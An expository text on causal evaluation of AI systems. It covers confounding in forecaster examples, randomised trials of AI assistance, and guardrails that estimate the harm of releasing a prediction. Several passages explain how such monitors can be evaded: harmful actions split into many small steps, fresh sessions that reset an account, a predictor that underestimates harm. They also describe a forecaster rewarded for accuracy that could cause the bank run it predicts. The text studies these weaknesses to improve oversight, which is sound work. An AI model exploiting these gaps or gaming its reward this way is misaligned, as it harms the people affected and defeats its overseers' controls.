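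*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) describes adjustment for measured confounders as a way of approximating random assignment. However, a capable AI may use evidence that its evaluator has not measured. Suppose the evaluator lacks E but has a credit rating that agrees with E for 80 per cent of weak banks and 80 per cent of sound ones. Adjusting for the rating gives failure probabilities of 0.285 with a warning and 0.070 without one, so the warning still seems to add 21 percentage points of risk.

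Even with a rating that agrees with E 99 per cent of the time, the adjusted comparison has the wrong sign, at +0.9 points, because the true effect is so small compared with the difference between weak and sound banks that a few misclassified banks can outweigh it. If an evaluator adjusts for many variables and still finds that the AI does harm, the reason may only be that the AI uses information in the balance sheets that those variables miss.

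One way to close this gap is to record everything the AI used. Once its inputs are fixed, only its internal randomness can change its output. If that randomness is unrelated to the bank's fate, comparing cases with identical inputs removes the confounding. But many systems have little or no internal randomness, so their outputs vary little or not at all across those cases, and the comparison can't be made.

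### When the evidence fixes the output

Suppose the forecaster warns about every weak bank and no other. Among 10,000 banks it warns about 2,000, of which 1,000 fail, and stays silent about 8,000, of which 400 fail. The adjustment formula asks for P(Y=1 | A=0, E=1), the failure rate of weak banks that received no warning. There are none, so the calculation is

P(Y=1, A=0, E=1) / P(A=0, E=1) = 0 / 0

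The rate for sound banks that received a warning is undefined for the same reason. This is a failure of positivity, and collecting data on more banks does not help, since every new weak bank receives a warning too. The causal model still determines what would happen to a weak bank without a warning, but the records contain no example of such a bank.

When an AI is perfectly consistent, an evaluator who uses all of its inputs therefore has no unwarned case to compare with each warned one, but using fewer inputs leaves out confounders. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) face the same difficulty in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* when predicting how an AI will act in new settings. They assume positivity, note that this rules out fully deterministic policies in the available data, and suggest the assumption is reasonable for a system that explores before settling on a course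 of action.

A small amount of randomness satisfies positivity but may still give poor estimates. If the forecaster omitted one warning in a thousand, a sample of 2,000 weak banks would include about two without a warning, far too few to estimate the failure rate of unwarned banks. A tiny chance of the noisy switch failing was enough because the AI calculated its probabilities from a model instead of counting cases.

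Developers can add randomness on purpose by having the system withhold a known fraction of its warnings. But withholding a warning can do harm or good, and the developers can't be sure beforehand which it will do. In the bank example, withholding a warning from a weak bank raises that bank's risk of failure by 10 percentage points.

### What the records show without the evidence

If an evaluator knows only which banks received warnings and which failed, the records still limit how large the effect can be, and these limits can be derived in a few lines. Bellot and colleagues credit work by Robins, Manski and Pearl between 1989 and 1999 with showing that such data bound the effect.

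To find the failure rate if every bank received a warning, divide the banks into those that did receive one and those that did not. For the warned banks, the records already give the answer: they contribute P(Y=1, A=1) = 0.0932. The other 74 per cent are the problem, because nobody saw what a warning would have done to them. At best none of them would have failed, and at worst all of them. So

0.0932 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) ≤ 0.0932 + 0.74 = 0.8332

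If no bank received a warning, the unwarned banks contribute P(Y=1, A=0) = 0.048, and the 26 per cent that were in fact warned could contribute anything from zero to 0.26:

0.048 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) ≤ 0.048 + 0.26 = 0.308

The effect is smallest when the lowest value of the upper line goes with the highest value of the lower line, and largest in the opposite case:

0.0932 − 0.308 = −0.215

0.8332 − 0.048 = +0.785

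The effect therefore lies between −0.215 and +0.785. This interval includes the true value, −0.028, but also values that would mean the forecaster causes great harm.

The interval is always exactly one unit wide. Its width is the proportion of banks for which nobody observed the outcome with a warning, plus the proportion for which nobody observed the outcome without one, and these always add up to 1. Before seeing any data, we know only that the effect lies between −1 and +1, so the records halve the range. But they can never determine the sign of the effect without further assumptions, because the interval always contains zero.

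Plausible assumptions can narrow the interval a good deal. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the forecaster warns about the more fragile banks, meaning that these banks would fail at least as often as the others if both groups were treated alike. The unwarned banks would then have failed at a rate of at most 0.358 with a warning, and the warned banks at a rate of at least 0.065 without one. The upper limit drops from 0.785 to 0.294, which equals the conditional comparison, so under this assumption the warnings raise the failure rate by at most that amount. The lower limit stays at −0.215.

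### Randomised trials

If a coin toss decides which banks receive a warning, nobody has to measure the evidence. Weak banks then make up about a fifth of both the warned and the unwarned group, and any other trait that existed before the toss, such as bad management or nervous depositors, is also about equally common in both.

The coin toss removes bias, but chance variation can easily hide an effect this small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 13.2 and 16 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs about 2,500 banks in each group.

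Researchers have run such trials mostly on AI assistance, where the action is giving people access to an AI and the outcome is how well they perform. Observational evidence is weak here for the same reason as in banking. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework for such studies, points out that if an organisation uses AI and performs better, this does not establish that the AI caused the improvement. The people who adopt AI may be more motivated, or the organisation may have changed in other ways at the same time.

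### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some people fear that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

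Several parts of the design protect the comparison. Everyone received the same four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. An independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. Participants necessarily knew their group, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

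The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This result is no evidence that AI helped and only very weak evidence that it did not. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

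The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The difference is significant if one counts only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But access to AI may affect who keeps attending, so leaving people out can bring back the confounding that randomisation removed. Comparing all 153 participants is safer, and Hong and colleagues do this for their main result.

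Results for individual tasks have a similar weakness. Participants chose what to work on, and they had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. If AI helped weaker participants get past the cell stage, more weak participants in the AI group would attempt to produce a virus, and AI would seem less useful for that task than it is. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on each task from the effects of task choice and earlier success.

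They also find that, within the AI group, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and they take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. But nobody randomised the amount of use, and struggling participants may have asked more questions, just as the forecaster warns more often about weak banks. This could hide a real benefit.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate applies to novices using mid-2025 models. The treatment changed partway through the trial, when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to the AI group.

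### Software developers with and without AI

Trials of programmers can use smaller units, because one person completes many tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. The measure was

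S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

Other studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work. AI can increase both without raising productivity, by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Here the developers defined each task before the coin toss, which prevents this.

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. It increased that time by 19 per cent, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. They had done each task only once, with AI or without it, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Their error is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of what an AI did for them.

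An earlier trial had found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a single complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 per cent, with a wide confidence interval. Both results can be correct, because the trials used different people, tasks and tools. Randomisation makes the comparison within a trial fair, but it does not guarantee that the result holds in other settings.

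Bellot and colleagues show this precisely with a medical example. Their two causal models agree completely on how two treatments perform in ordinary patients, so no trial on those patients could distinguish the models. If a second drug then fixes the patients' blood pressure, the models rank the treatments in opposite orders, with average scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in the first model and 0.8 and 0.4 in the second.

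### Tasks that developers will not do without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18 per cent for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase). METR calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, because both the developers and the tasks had become a selected group.

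Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

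Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer withholds the tenth task, even a flawless trial on the other nine will show no saving.

This selection happens before the coin toss, so the comparison remains fair for the tasks that developers submit, but it gives the wrong answer for their work as a whole. Selection after the coin toss is worse because it makes the two groups of tasks differ. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the remaining work without AI would look quicker than it was. METR nevertheless considers this the less severe problem and thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI.

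Positivity fails again for developers who refuse to work without AI. Their probability of taking the action "no AI" is zero, so neither records nor a voluntary trial can show how they would perform without it. As an AI system becomes more useful, more developers are likely to refuse to work without it, which makes its usefulness harder to measure.

METR is considering several changes. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept the restriction on AI use. Setting the tasks itself would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. METR could also randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce selective submission of tasks, but more developers would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR also plans to study ordinary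 records of AI use, which would not require anyone to work without AI, but developers would still choose which tasks to give to it.

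## Impact as the effect of releasing an output

Bengio and colleagues define impact by comparing the probability of a harm if the system releases a prediction with the probability of the same harm if it releases nothing. They apply this comparison first to one prediction and then to everything the system releases. They designed the definition for estimating an output's effect before anyone reads it, which is necessary when a single output could start a bank run. This estimate requires a causal model, because a randomised trial measures the effect of an AI system only after people have used it.

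### The predictor and its released output

The system they propose, called Scientist AI, works with statements that are either true or false, such as "this bank will fail within a year". Given a query (x, y), it estimates the probability that y is true if x is true. The definitions depend on keeping these objects apart:

- P_n, the posterior, contains the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a prior P₀ and a dataset D_n of n observations, so P_n(·) = P₀(· | D_n).
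- Q, the trained predictor, approximates P_n, which is far too expensive to compute exactly.
- Q̃, the deployed output, is what the system releases in answer to each query. It is either a number or the symbol "noprediction".

When Q estimates that a bank will fail, depositors react only to the released answer, Q̃, and not to the estimate inside the computer. Bengio and colleagues therefore give Q̃ its own variables in the causal model, where they can affect later events. The intervention do(Q̃(y|x) = q) sets the released answer to q without changing Q or the evidence behind it.

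The dataset stores most text as claims. If a newspaper calls a bank unsound, the dataset records that the newspaper said so on a certain date, and whether the bank is unsound remains an unknown for Q to estimate. A guardrail needs this distinction because it relies on the probability that the bank will fail, which may differ from the probability that people will say it will.

### Why the dataset stays fixed

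Both sides of the comparison use the same dataset, because an intervention on Q̃ leaves beliefs about the past unchanged. For Bengio and colleagues, the past includes the dataset, the candidate causal models and anything that could have caused an item in the dataset. The future includes every released output and whatever follows from it. They allow only causal models in which a release cannot affect the data the predictor has already learned from.

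If exactly one candidate model W is true, the probability of a harm H is an average over these models, with the same weights P_n(W) whether the system releases q or stays silent. In the earlier example of depositors who may panic and owners who may raise capital, releasing the warning therefore raises the log-odds of failure by 0.65. The guardrail should not treat the system's warning as further evidence and change the weights. The system computed the warning from D_n, and P_n already reflects everything in D_n, so changing the weights would count the same data twice.

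Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows the same causal mechanism as some past event, so Q could learn the effects of its releases before it has released anything. For example, depositors' reactions to a credit agency's downgrade could be evidence of how they will react to an AI's warning, provided they trust the two sources equally. Training can also include interventional questions generated from sampled causal graphs, and toy situations that developers build so that a prediction influences the outcome. Any consequences that people observe after a real release go into a larger dataset for a later training run.

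### The rise in log-odds from one release

For a single query, Bengio and colleagues define the impact of releasing q as

Δrel_Q(c, x, y, q) = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y|x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y|x) = noprediction))

Here c is the context in which the system answers, which may include its earlier answers. The surrounding software chooses q so that it still matches Q's prediction as closely as possible once people have reacted to it. The intervention fixes the answer to this one query and leaves the rule for answering all other queries unchanged.

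Under the withholding rule, the system outputs "noprediction" if Δrel_Q is at least a threshold α, and otherwise releases q. If α is positive and releasing q lowers the risk, the system releases q whether Δrel_Q records the fall as a negative number or as zero.

Suppose α is 0.1. If a public warning would raise a sound bank's probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.02, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, which exceeds α, so the system withholds the warning. If a warning would lower a weak bank's probability of failure from 0.6 to 0.5, the log-odds would change by −0.405, so the system releases it even though half of such banks still fail. Designers do not have to assume that the risk without the release is small.

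The same Q makes the prediction and estimates the harm from releasing it. If Q underestimates that harm, the rule lets the prediction through. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting the threshold α low to allow for errors in the estimate, but this does not help when Q's estimate leaves out the danger altogether.

### How the log-odds scale behaves

A rise in the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.02 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 both add one percentage point, or 100 failures among 10,000 banks. The first rise is 0.70 in log-odds and the second is 0.04, so with α at 0.1 the guardrail would prevent the first 100 failures and permit the second 100.

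For small probabilities, the rise in log-odds is close to the logarithm of the ratio between the two risks, so doubling a small risk always adds about 0.7. The log-odds scale is useful when the harm is a catastrophe. An output that raised the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 200 would add 8.5 on this scale, but a rule that withheld only outputs adding at least one percentage point would release it. However, the scale is equally sensitive to changes that hardly matter. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a billion to two in a billion, however useful the answer was.

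Bengio and colleagues avoid infinite log-odds by replacing any probability below a small number ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. The choice of ε can hide large proportional changes. If ε is 0.001, a rise from one in a billion to one in ten thousand counts as zero, because both probabilities are replaced with 0.001. For a catastrophic harm, ε would have to be far smaller.

Another property of the scale appears when the guardrail does not know which kind of case it faces. In the bank example, intervening to issue a warning changes the log-odds of failure as follows:

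| Banks | Failure without warning | Failure with warning | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of weakness | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.405 |
| No such evidence | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.234 |
| All | 0.160 | 0.132 | −0.225 |

The change in log-odds for all banks together is smaller than the change for either kind of bank. This happens because the log-odds of an average probability is generally not the average of the log-odds. Confounding is not the cause, since every figure comes from an intervention. Differences in probability do average, so the overall fall of 2.8 percentage points is the weighted average of the falls for the two kinds of bank, 10 points and 1 point.

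This can make a guardrail's decisions inconsistent. Suppose we reverse the figures, so that an output raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.60 for weak banks and from 0.04 to 0.05 for sound ones, and set α at 0.23. If the guardrail is told that the bank is weak, it calculates a rise of 0.405 and withholds the output. If it is told that the bank is sound, it calculates 0.234 and also withholds the output. If it is told neither, it calculates 0.225 and releases the output. The same α can therefore be stricter when the guardrail has more information, so designers must consider how much information Q has about each case when they choose α.

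### The impact of a whole policy

The second definition applies to everything the system releases. Let γ_Q be the guarded policy, the rule that maps each query to Q's prediction or to "noprediction" according to the threshold α. Its impact is

a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | do(Q̃ = γ_Q)) − logit P_n(H | do(Q̃ ≡ noprediction))

The baseline is constant silence, in which the system answers no query. Designers set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total rise they will accept, and Q counts as dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe.

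In the bank example, every warning lowers the risk and so passes the guardrail. The forecaster's usual policy lowers the failure rate from 16 to 14.12 per cent, which changes the log-odds by −0.147. Imposing a warning on every bank changes the log-odds by −0.225.

This definition uses P_n where the first used Q, so a predictor cannot pass by underestimating the harm it does. Suppose a release raises the risk of a bank run from 0.01 to 0.03 under P_n, a rise of 1.12 in log-odds, but only to 0.0105 under Q, a rise of 0.05. The guardrail uses Q, so with α at 0.1 it releases the output, but the policy's impact still includes the full effect. Nobody can compute P_n exactly, so this definition is a standard for analysing predictors, and a running system cannot apply it directly.

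Bengio and colleagues use the standard to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how closely they fit the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the random start of training, and C_bad is the maximum factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a group. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, this probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but showing that the two numbers are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its released answers. They expect R_shell to be small because a predictor would have to make many errors that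 all favour the same outcome to cause the harms they consider.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration and say that their theorem does not assume independence, but the figure depends heavily on it. If a single mistaken belief about how vulnerable people respond to flattery produced all 10,000 errors, the share would be one in a hundred.

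Experiments could refute an estimate of R_shell but could hardly prove one. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones that fit the objective about equally well. Finding many would show that they are not rare, but finding none might only mean that the search was poor.

### Small effects that add up

Suppose each of 100 releases raises the log-odds of a banking crisis by 0.05. If α is 0.1, every release passes the guardrail. The first raises the probability only from 0.001 to 0.00105. But if the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5 in total and the probability reaches about 0.13.

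The rule misses the danger even if every estimate in this sequence is correct, because it compares each release with a world that already contains the earlier ones. By the hundredth release, the probability of a crisis if the system now releases nothing is already 0.12, so the measured increase is as small as it was for the first. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare doesn't apply here either. It concerns predictors that make coordinated errors, but even a perfect predictor behind the same guardrail would release all 100 outputs.

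The rises in log-odds from individual releases also need not sum to their combined effect. Suppose the system is about to send two warnings at the same moment, and either alone would start a run on a bank. If the guardrail evaluates each warning on the assumption that the other will be sent, each release has an impact of zero, because withholding one warning would not prevent the run. The policy of sending both still causes the run.

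Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap between single releases and the whole trajectory. They add the condition that a_H(P_n) must not exceed A_safe, so even the ideal predictor must be safe behind the guardrail. They say designers must check or assume this for each harm and each way of deploying the system. If the number of releases is limited, designers could divide the total allowance among them. With A_safe at 1 and 100 releases, α would be 0.01, and a crisis probability of 0.001 could rise to at most about 0.0027. This again assumes that the rises add up, and Bengio and colleagues leave designers to establish how single rises combine in any concrete deployment.

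Chen's (2026) theoretical working paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a running account that charges an AI agent a toll for every action with outside effects, such as a payment or an email. The toll is the difference between the risk of loss if the agent takes the action and the risk if it takes a safe default instead, assuming the agent follows the same rule for later actions in both cases. For sending an email, the default might be saving a draft. A contract fixes the defaults in advance so that the operator cannot choose one that makes the toll look small.

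An agent might try to lower its tolls by splitting one large action into many small ones. Chen prevents this by charging according to the total exposure so far. If Φ(E) is the charge for a total exposure of E, an action that increases the exposure by d costs

Φ(E + d) − Φ(E)

Suppose Φ is the square of the total paid out, in thousands of dollars, and the penalty for each payment is the amount it adds to Φ. A single payment of $10,000 has a penalty of 100. A hundred payments of $100 also have a total penalty of 100, because each penalty takes the earlier payments into account. If each payment were penalized as though it were the first, its penalty would be 0.01, and the total for all hundred would be only 1. The guardrail's rule for single releases has a similar weakness, because it allows a small step no matter how many steps came before it.

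The total stays the same only if past actions affect the risk through the recorded exposure and nothing else inside the account. An agent that can open a new session or act through another company may start again from zero. For Chen, preventing this depends on how the contract defines the account.

Chen also describes a budget that limits the total toll. Before each action, the software compares a cautious upper estimate of the toll with what remains of the budget. If the estimate fits, the agent acts and the software subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise the software blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. If there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all the upper estimates are high enough, the total toll has at least the same chance of staying within the budget. A similar budget of 1 in log-odds would stop the 100 releases after the twentieth. But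 Chen's tolls measure loss, so applying the method to log-odds would require a proof that the rises combine in the right way.

The effect of one action and the effect of a set of permissions can also differ in the other direction. Chen shows that permission to take a harmful and irreversible action can have a positive price and still leave the worst case unchanged. If an agent may already make an irreversible payment of a million dollars, permission to pay a thousand dollars adds a new way to lose money, but an insurer who reserves enough for the largest single loss doesn't need to reserve more.

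### The causal model, the harm and silence

These calculations depend on the causal model. Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one candidate model is correct, but the dataset may not contain enough information to identify it. If a new payment app lets depositors withdraw their money in minutes, and the data contain nothing similar, P_n may greatly underestimate the risk of a run. Both definitions would then assign a low impact to a warning that causes a run. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether P_n accounts for the relevant dangers.

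Designers must also choose H. Bengio and colleagues concede that specifying harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably already solve the problem of making AI do what people intend. They think a rougher H is enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, without giving the predictor a goal. The predictor can also consider several interpretations of H, so a dangerous reading of an ambiguous harm raises its estimate of the risk.

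Even a clearly defined H can omit other harms that matter. If H is the failure of one bank, a warning that saves that bank by driving depositors out of neighbouring banks counts as having a favourable impact. H also either happens or doesn't, so it can miss differences in severity. If H means that more than 50 banks fail, and 60 are certain to fail anyway, a release that brings down 500 others does not change the probability of H. Designers could define several harms at different levels of severity, but they would have to choose a threshold for each.

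The comparison with "noprediction" assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice because nothing happens by default. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis when giving no answer carries its own risks. A guardrail that vets another AI's actions likewise needs a safe action to fall back on.

The paper is theoretical and reports no trained system. It specifies what turning raw text into recorded claims and facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for doing so. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. LawZero proposes experiments to test those assumptions. It also expects the predictor to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions, which would require forecasting the effects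 of those actions.

### Tests of agents' forecasts

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested such forecasts in artificial worlds where the true effect of every action is known. Each world is a structural causal model with 10 or 20 variables that influence one another from one time step to the next. An agent can set the values of one or two of them. It learns a forward model from 10,000 steps of data to predict how the world will change after an action. It then receives six possible actions, simulates each for three steps and discards those that would push a designated variable past a safety limit. It picks the remaining action that best serves its goal, or does nothing if none remain.

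Madapathi compared a forward model built from separate causal mechanisms with three neural networks that have no such structure. The scores measure how often the agent's choices broke the safety limit, on a scale where 0 is the rate of an agent that simulates the true mechanisms and 1 is the rate of an agent that predicts no change at all:

| Forward model | 10 variables, sets one | 10 variables, sets two | 20 variables, sets one | 20 variables, sets two |
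|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best network without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, using variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The scale does not show how common violations were. If the agent with the true mechanisms broke the limit in 10 per cent of episodes and the agent that predicted no change broke it in 34 per cent, a score of 0.25 would mean a violation in 16 per cent of episodes. Even the agent with the true mechanisms sometimes breaks the limit, because it observes the world with some error and cannot foresee random disturbances.

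Causal structure helped most when agents set two variables at once, which never happened in the training data. A model with a separate mechanism for each variable can combine what it learned about each one. With 10 variables and single actions, the causal model's advantage over the best network was within the noise, and it did better in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons.

The other networks did worse partly because of how they handled actions. All three improved when Madapathi added code that overwrote a variable with the value the agent had set, as an intervention does. The networks in the second row of the table included this code.

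In the 10-variable worlds, the causal model using the observed variables recovered every arrow in the true graph and added no false ones. Supplying the true graph from the start lowered its score for single actions only from 0.25 to 0.24, so most of the remaining violations must have come from errors in the estimated mechanisms. The definitions of Bengio and colleagues also require accurate mechanisms, because they compare probabilities with a numerical threshold.

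The results in the last row are poor for a different reason, which is that when the model learned its own variables, setting one did not correspond to setting the intended variable in the world. Bengio and colleagues name their variables in ordinary language and assume that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will interpret the names as people intend. If it did not, intervening on "the released warning" could give the effect of something else.

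An earlier version of Madapathi's paper claimed that the causal model cut safety violations by a factor of 36 compared with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned a graph with no arrows, and that the task tested only whether a model had learned that setting a variable to a value gives it that value.

The new tests are better designed but still easy compared with forecasting a bank run. The actions in the training data were random, so nothing confounded their effects, and the agents had to look only three steps ahead. Madapathi did not test any language models.

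## Predictions that change what they predict

A public warning that a bank may fail can itself cause or prevent the failure. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from cases like this that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument and gives two more examples. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and the road fills with traffic.

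*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative" for such predictions in machine learning. In the paper's example, a lender estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default even more likely. The paper uses θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model with those settings. D(θ) is the interventional distribution that follows from do(θ).

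### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Some forecasts remain correct even after people have reacted to them. Bengio and colleagues express this as a consistency condition on a released prediction q:

q = Q(y | x, do(output = q))

The released number must equal the predictor's estimate of y, including the effects of releasing that number. If R(q) is the probability of failure after someone publishes q, and the predictor has learned R correctly, the condition is R(q) = q.

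In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern by proving that a consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous. The proof needs only a graph of R(q) against q. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at q = 0 and ends on or below it at q = 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where R(q) = q and the forecast comes true. But there may be several such points, and the theorem does not show that any of them is a good outcome.

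### Two correct forecasts of one bank run

In another invented example, depositors withdraw their money whenever a bank's published risk of failure exceeds 0.5, and the bank then fails with probability 0.9. If the published risk is 0.5 or less, or if there is no forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.1.

| Published risk | Probability of failure afterwards | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
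| 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |

Both 0.1 and 0.9 are self-consistent forecasts. If a forecaster published 0.9 for a thousand such banks, about 900 would fail, and an auditor would find the forecasts well calibrated. But about 800 of the failed banks would have survived if the forecaster had published 0.1 or nothing. The forecast of 0.9 is accurate but raises the probability of failure by 0.8 (4.4 in log-odds), whereas a forecast of 0.3 is off by 20 percentage points and doesn't change the probability.

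Accuracy therefore does not limit impact. Scoring the forecasts more carefully does not help, because both consistent forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same combination of accuracy and self-fulfilling influence in medicine.

Now suppose that the authorities rescue any bank with a published risk of failure above 0.5. A rescued bank fails with probability 0.1, and any other bank fails with probability 0.9. No forecast is consistent, because publishing a risk above 0.5 lowers the actual risk to 0.1, while publishing 0.5 or less leaves it at 0.9. The 1954 theorem does not apply because R jumps at 0.5. If support increased smoothly with the forecast, so that R(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q, publishing 0.5 would be consistent.

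### What a reward for accuracy encourages

The two forecasts in the bank run example have the same expected squared error only because 0.1 is as far from 0 as 0.9 is from 1. If a run made failure 99 per cent likely, the forecast that started it would have an expected squared error of 0.0099 instead of 0.09. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its forecasts once published would then score better by causing the run.

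Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and separate it from learning by splitting the error of a new model θ that replaces a current model φ:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the new model's error on today's data, which it can reduce by learning. The bracketed term is the change in its error when the data shift in response to the new model. A model can reduce this second term by making people's behaviour easier to predict.

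Steering can also make the best-scoring forecast false. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on q, the forecast probability of heads. If that chance is, for illustration, 0.6 + 0.3(q − 0.5), the only forecast that matches the resulting chance is about 0.643, with an expected squared error of 0.230. Publishing 0.75 lowers the error to 0.225, although the chance of heads is then only 0.675. The higher forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also moves that chance further from even odds, which makes the result easier to predict.

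Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, reward honest forecasts when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts do have influence, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. In simulations, the gap often exceeded 5 to 10 per cent. For yes-or-no questions, if the influence is bounded, designers can construct rules that bring the best report as close as they like to a consistent one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even where such rules exist, they would not help the bank, since 0.9 is already consistent.

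### Retraining on the results

Developers often respond to shifting data by retraining the model on recent outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its use produces gives the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data do not depend too strongly on the model.

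When a single yes-or-no forecast is scored by squared error and repeatedly updated, it converges to a stable value if any change in the forecast moves the probability of the outcome by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of that change. Suppose a forecast of q leads to a failure rate of R(q) = 0.05 + 0.5q, and each new forecast equals the failure rate that followed the last one. A first forecast of 0.5 is followed by 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and so on, with the distance to the stable value of 0.1 halving each time.

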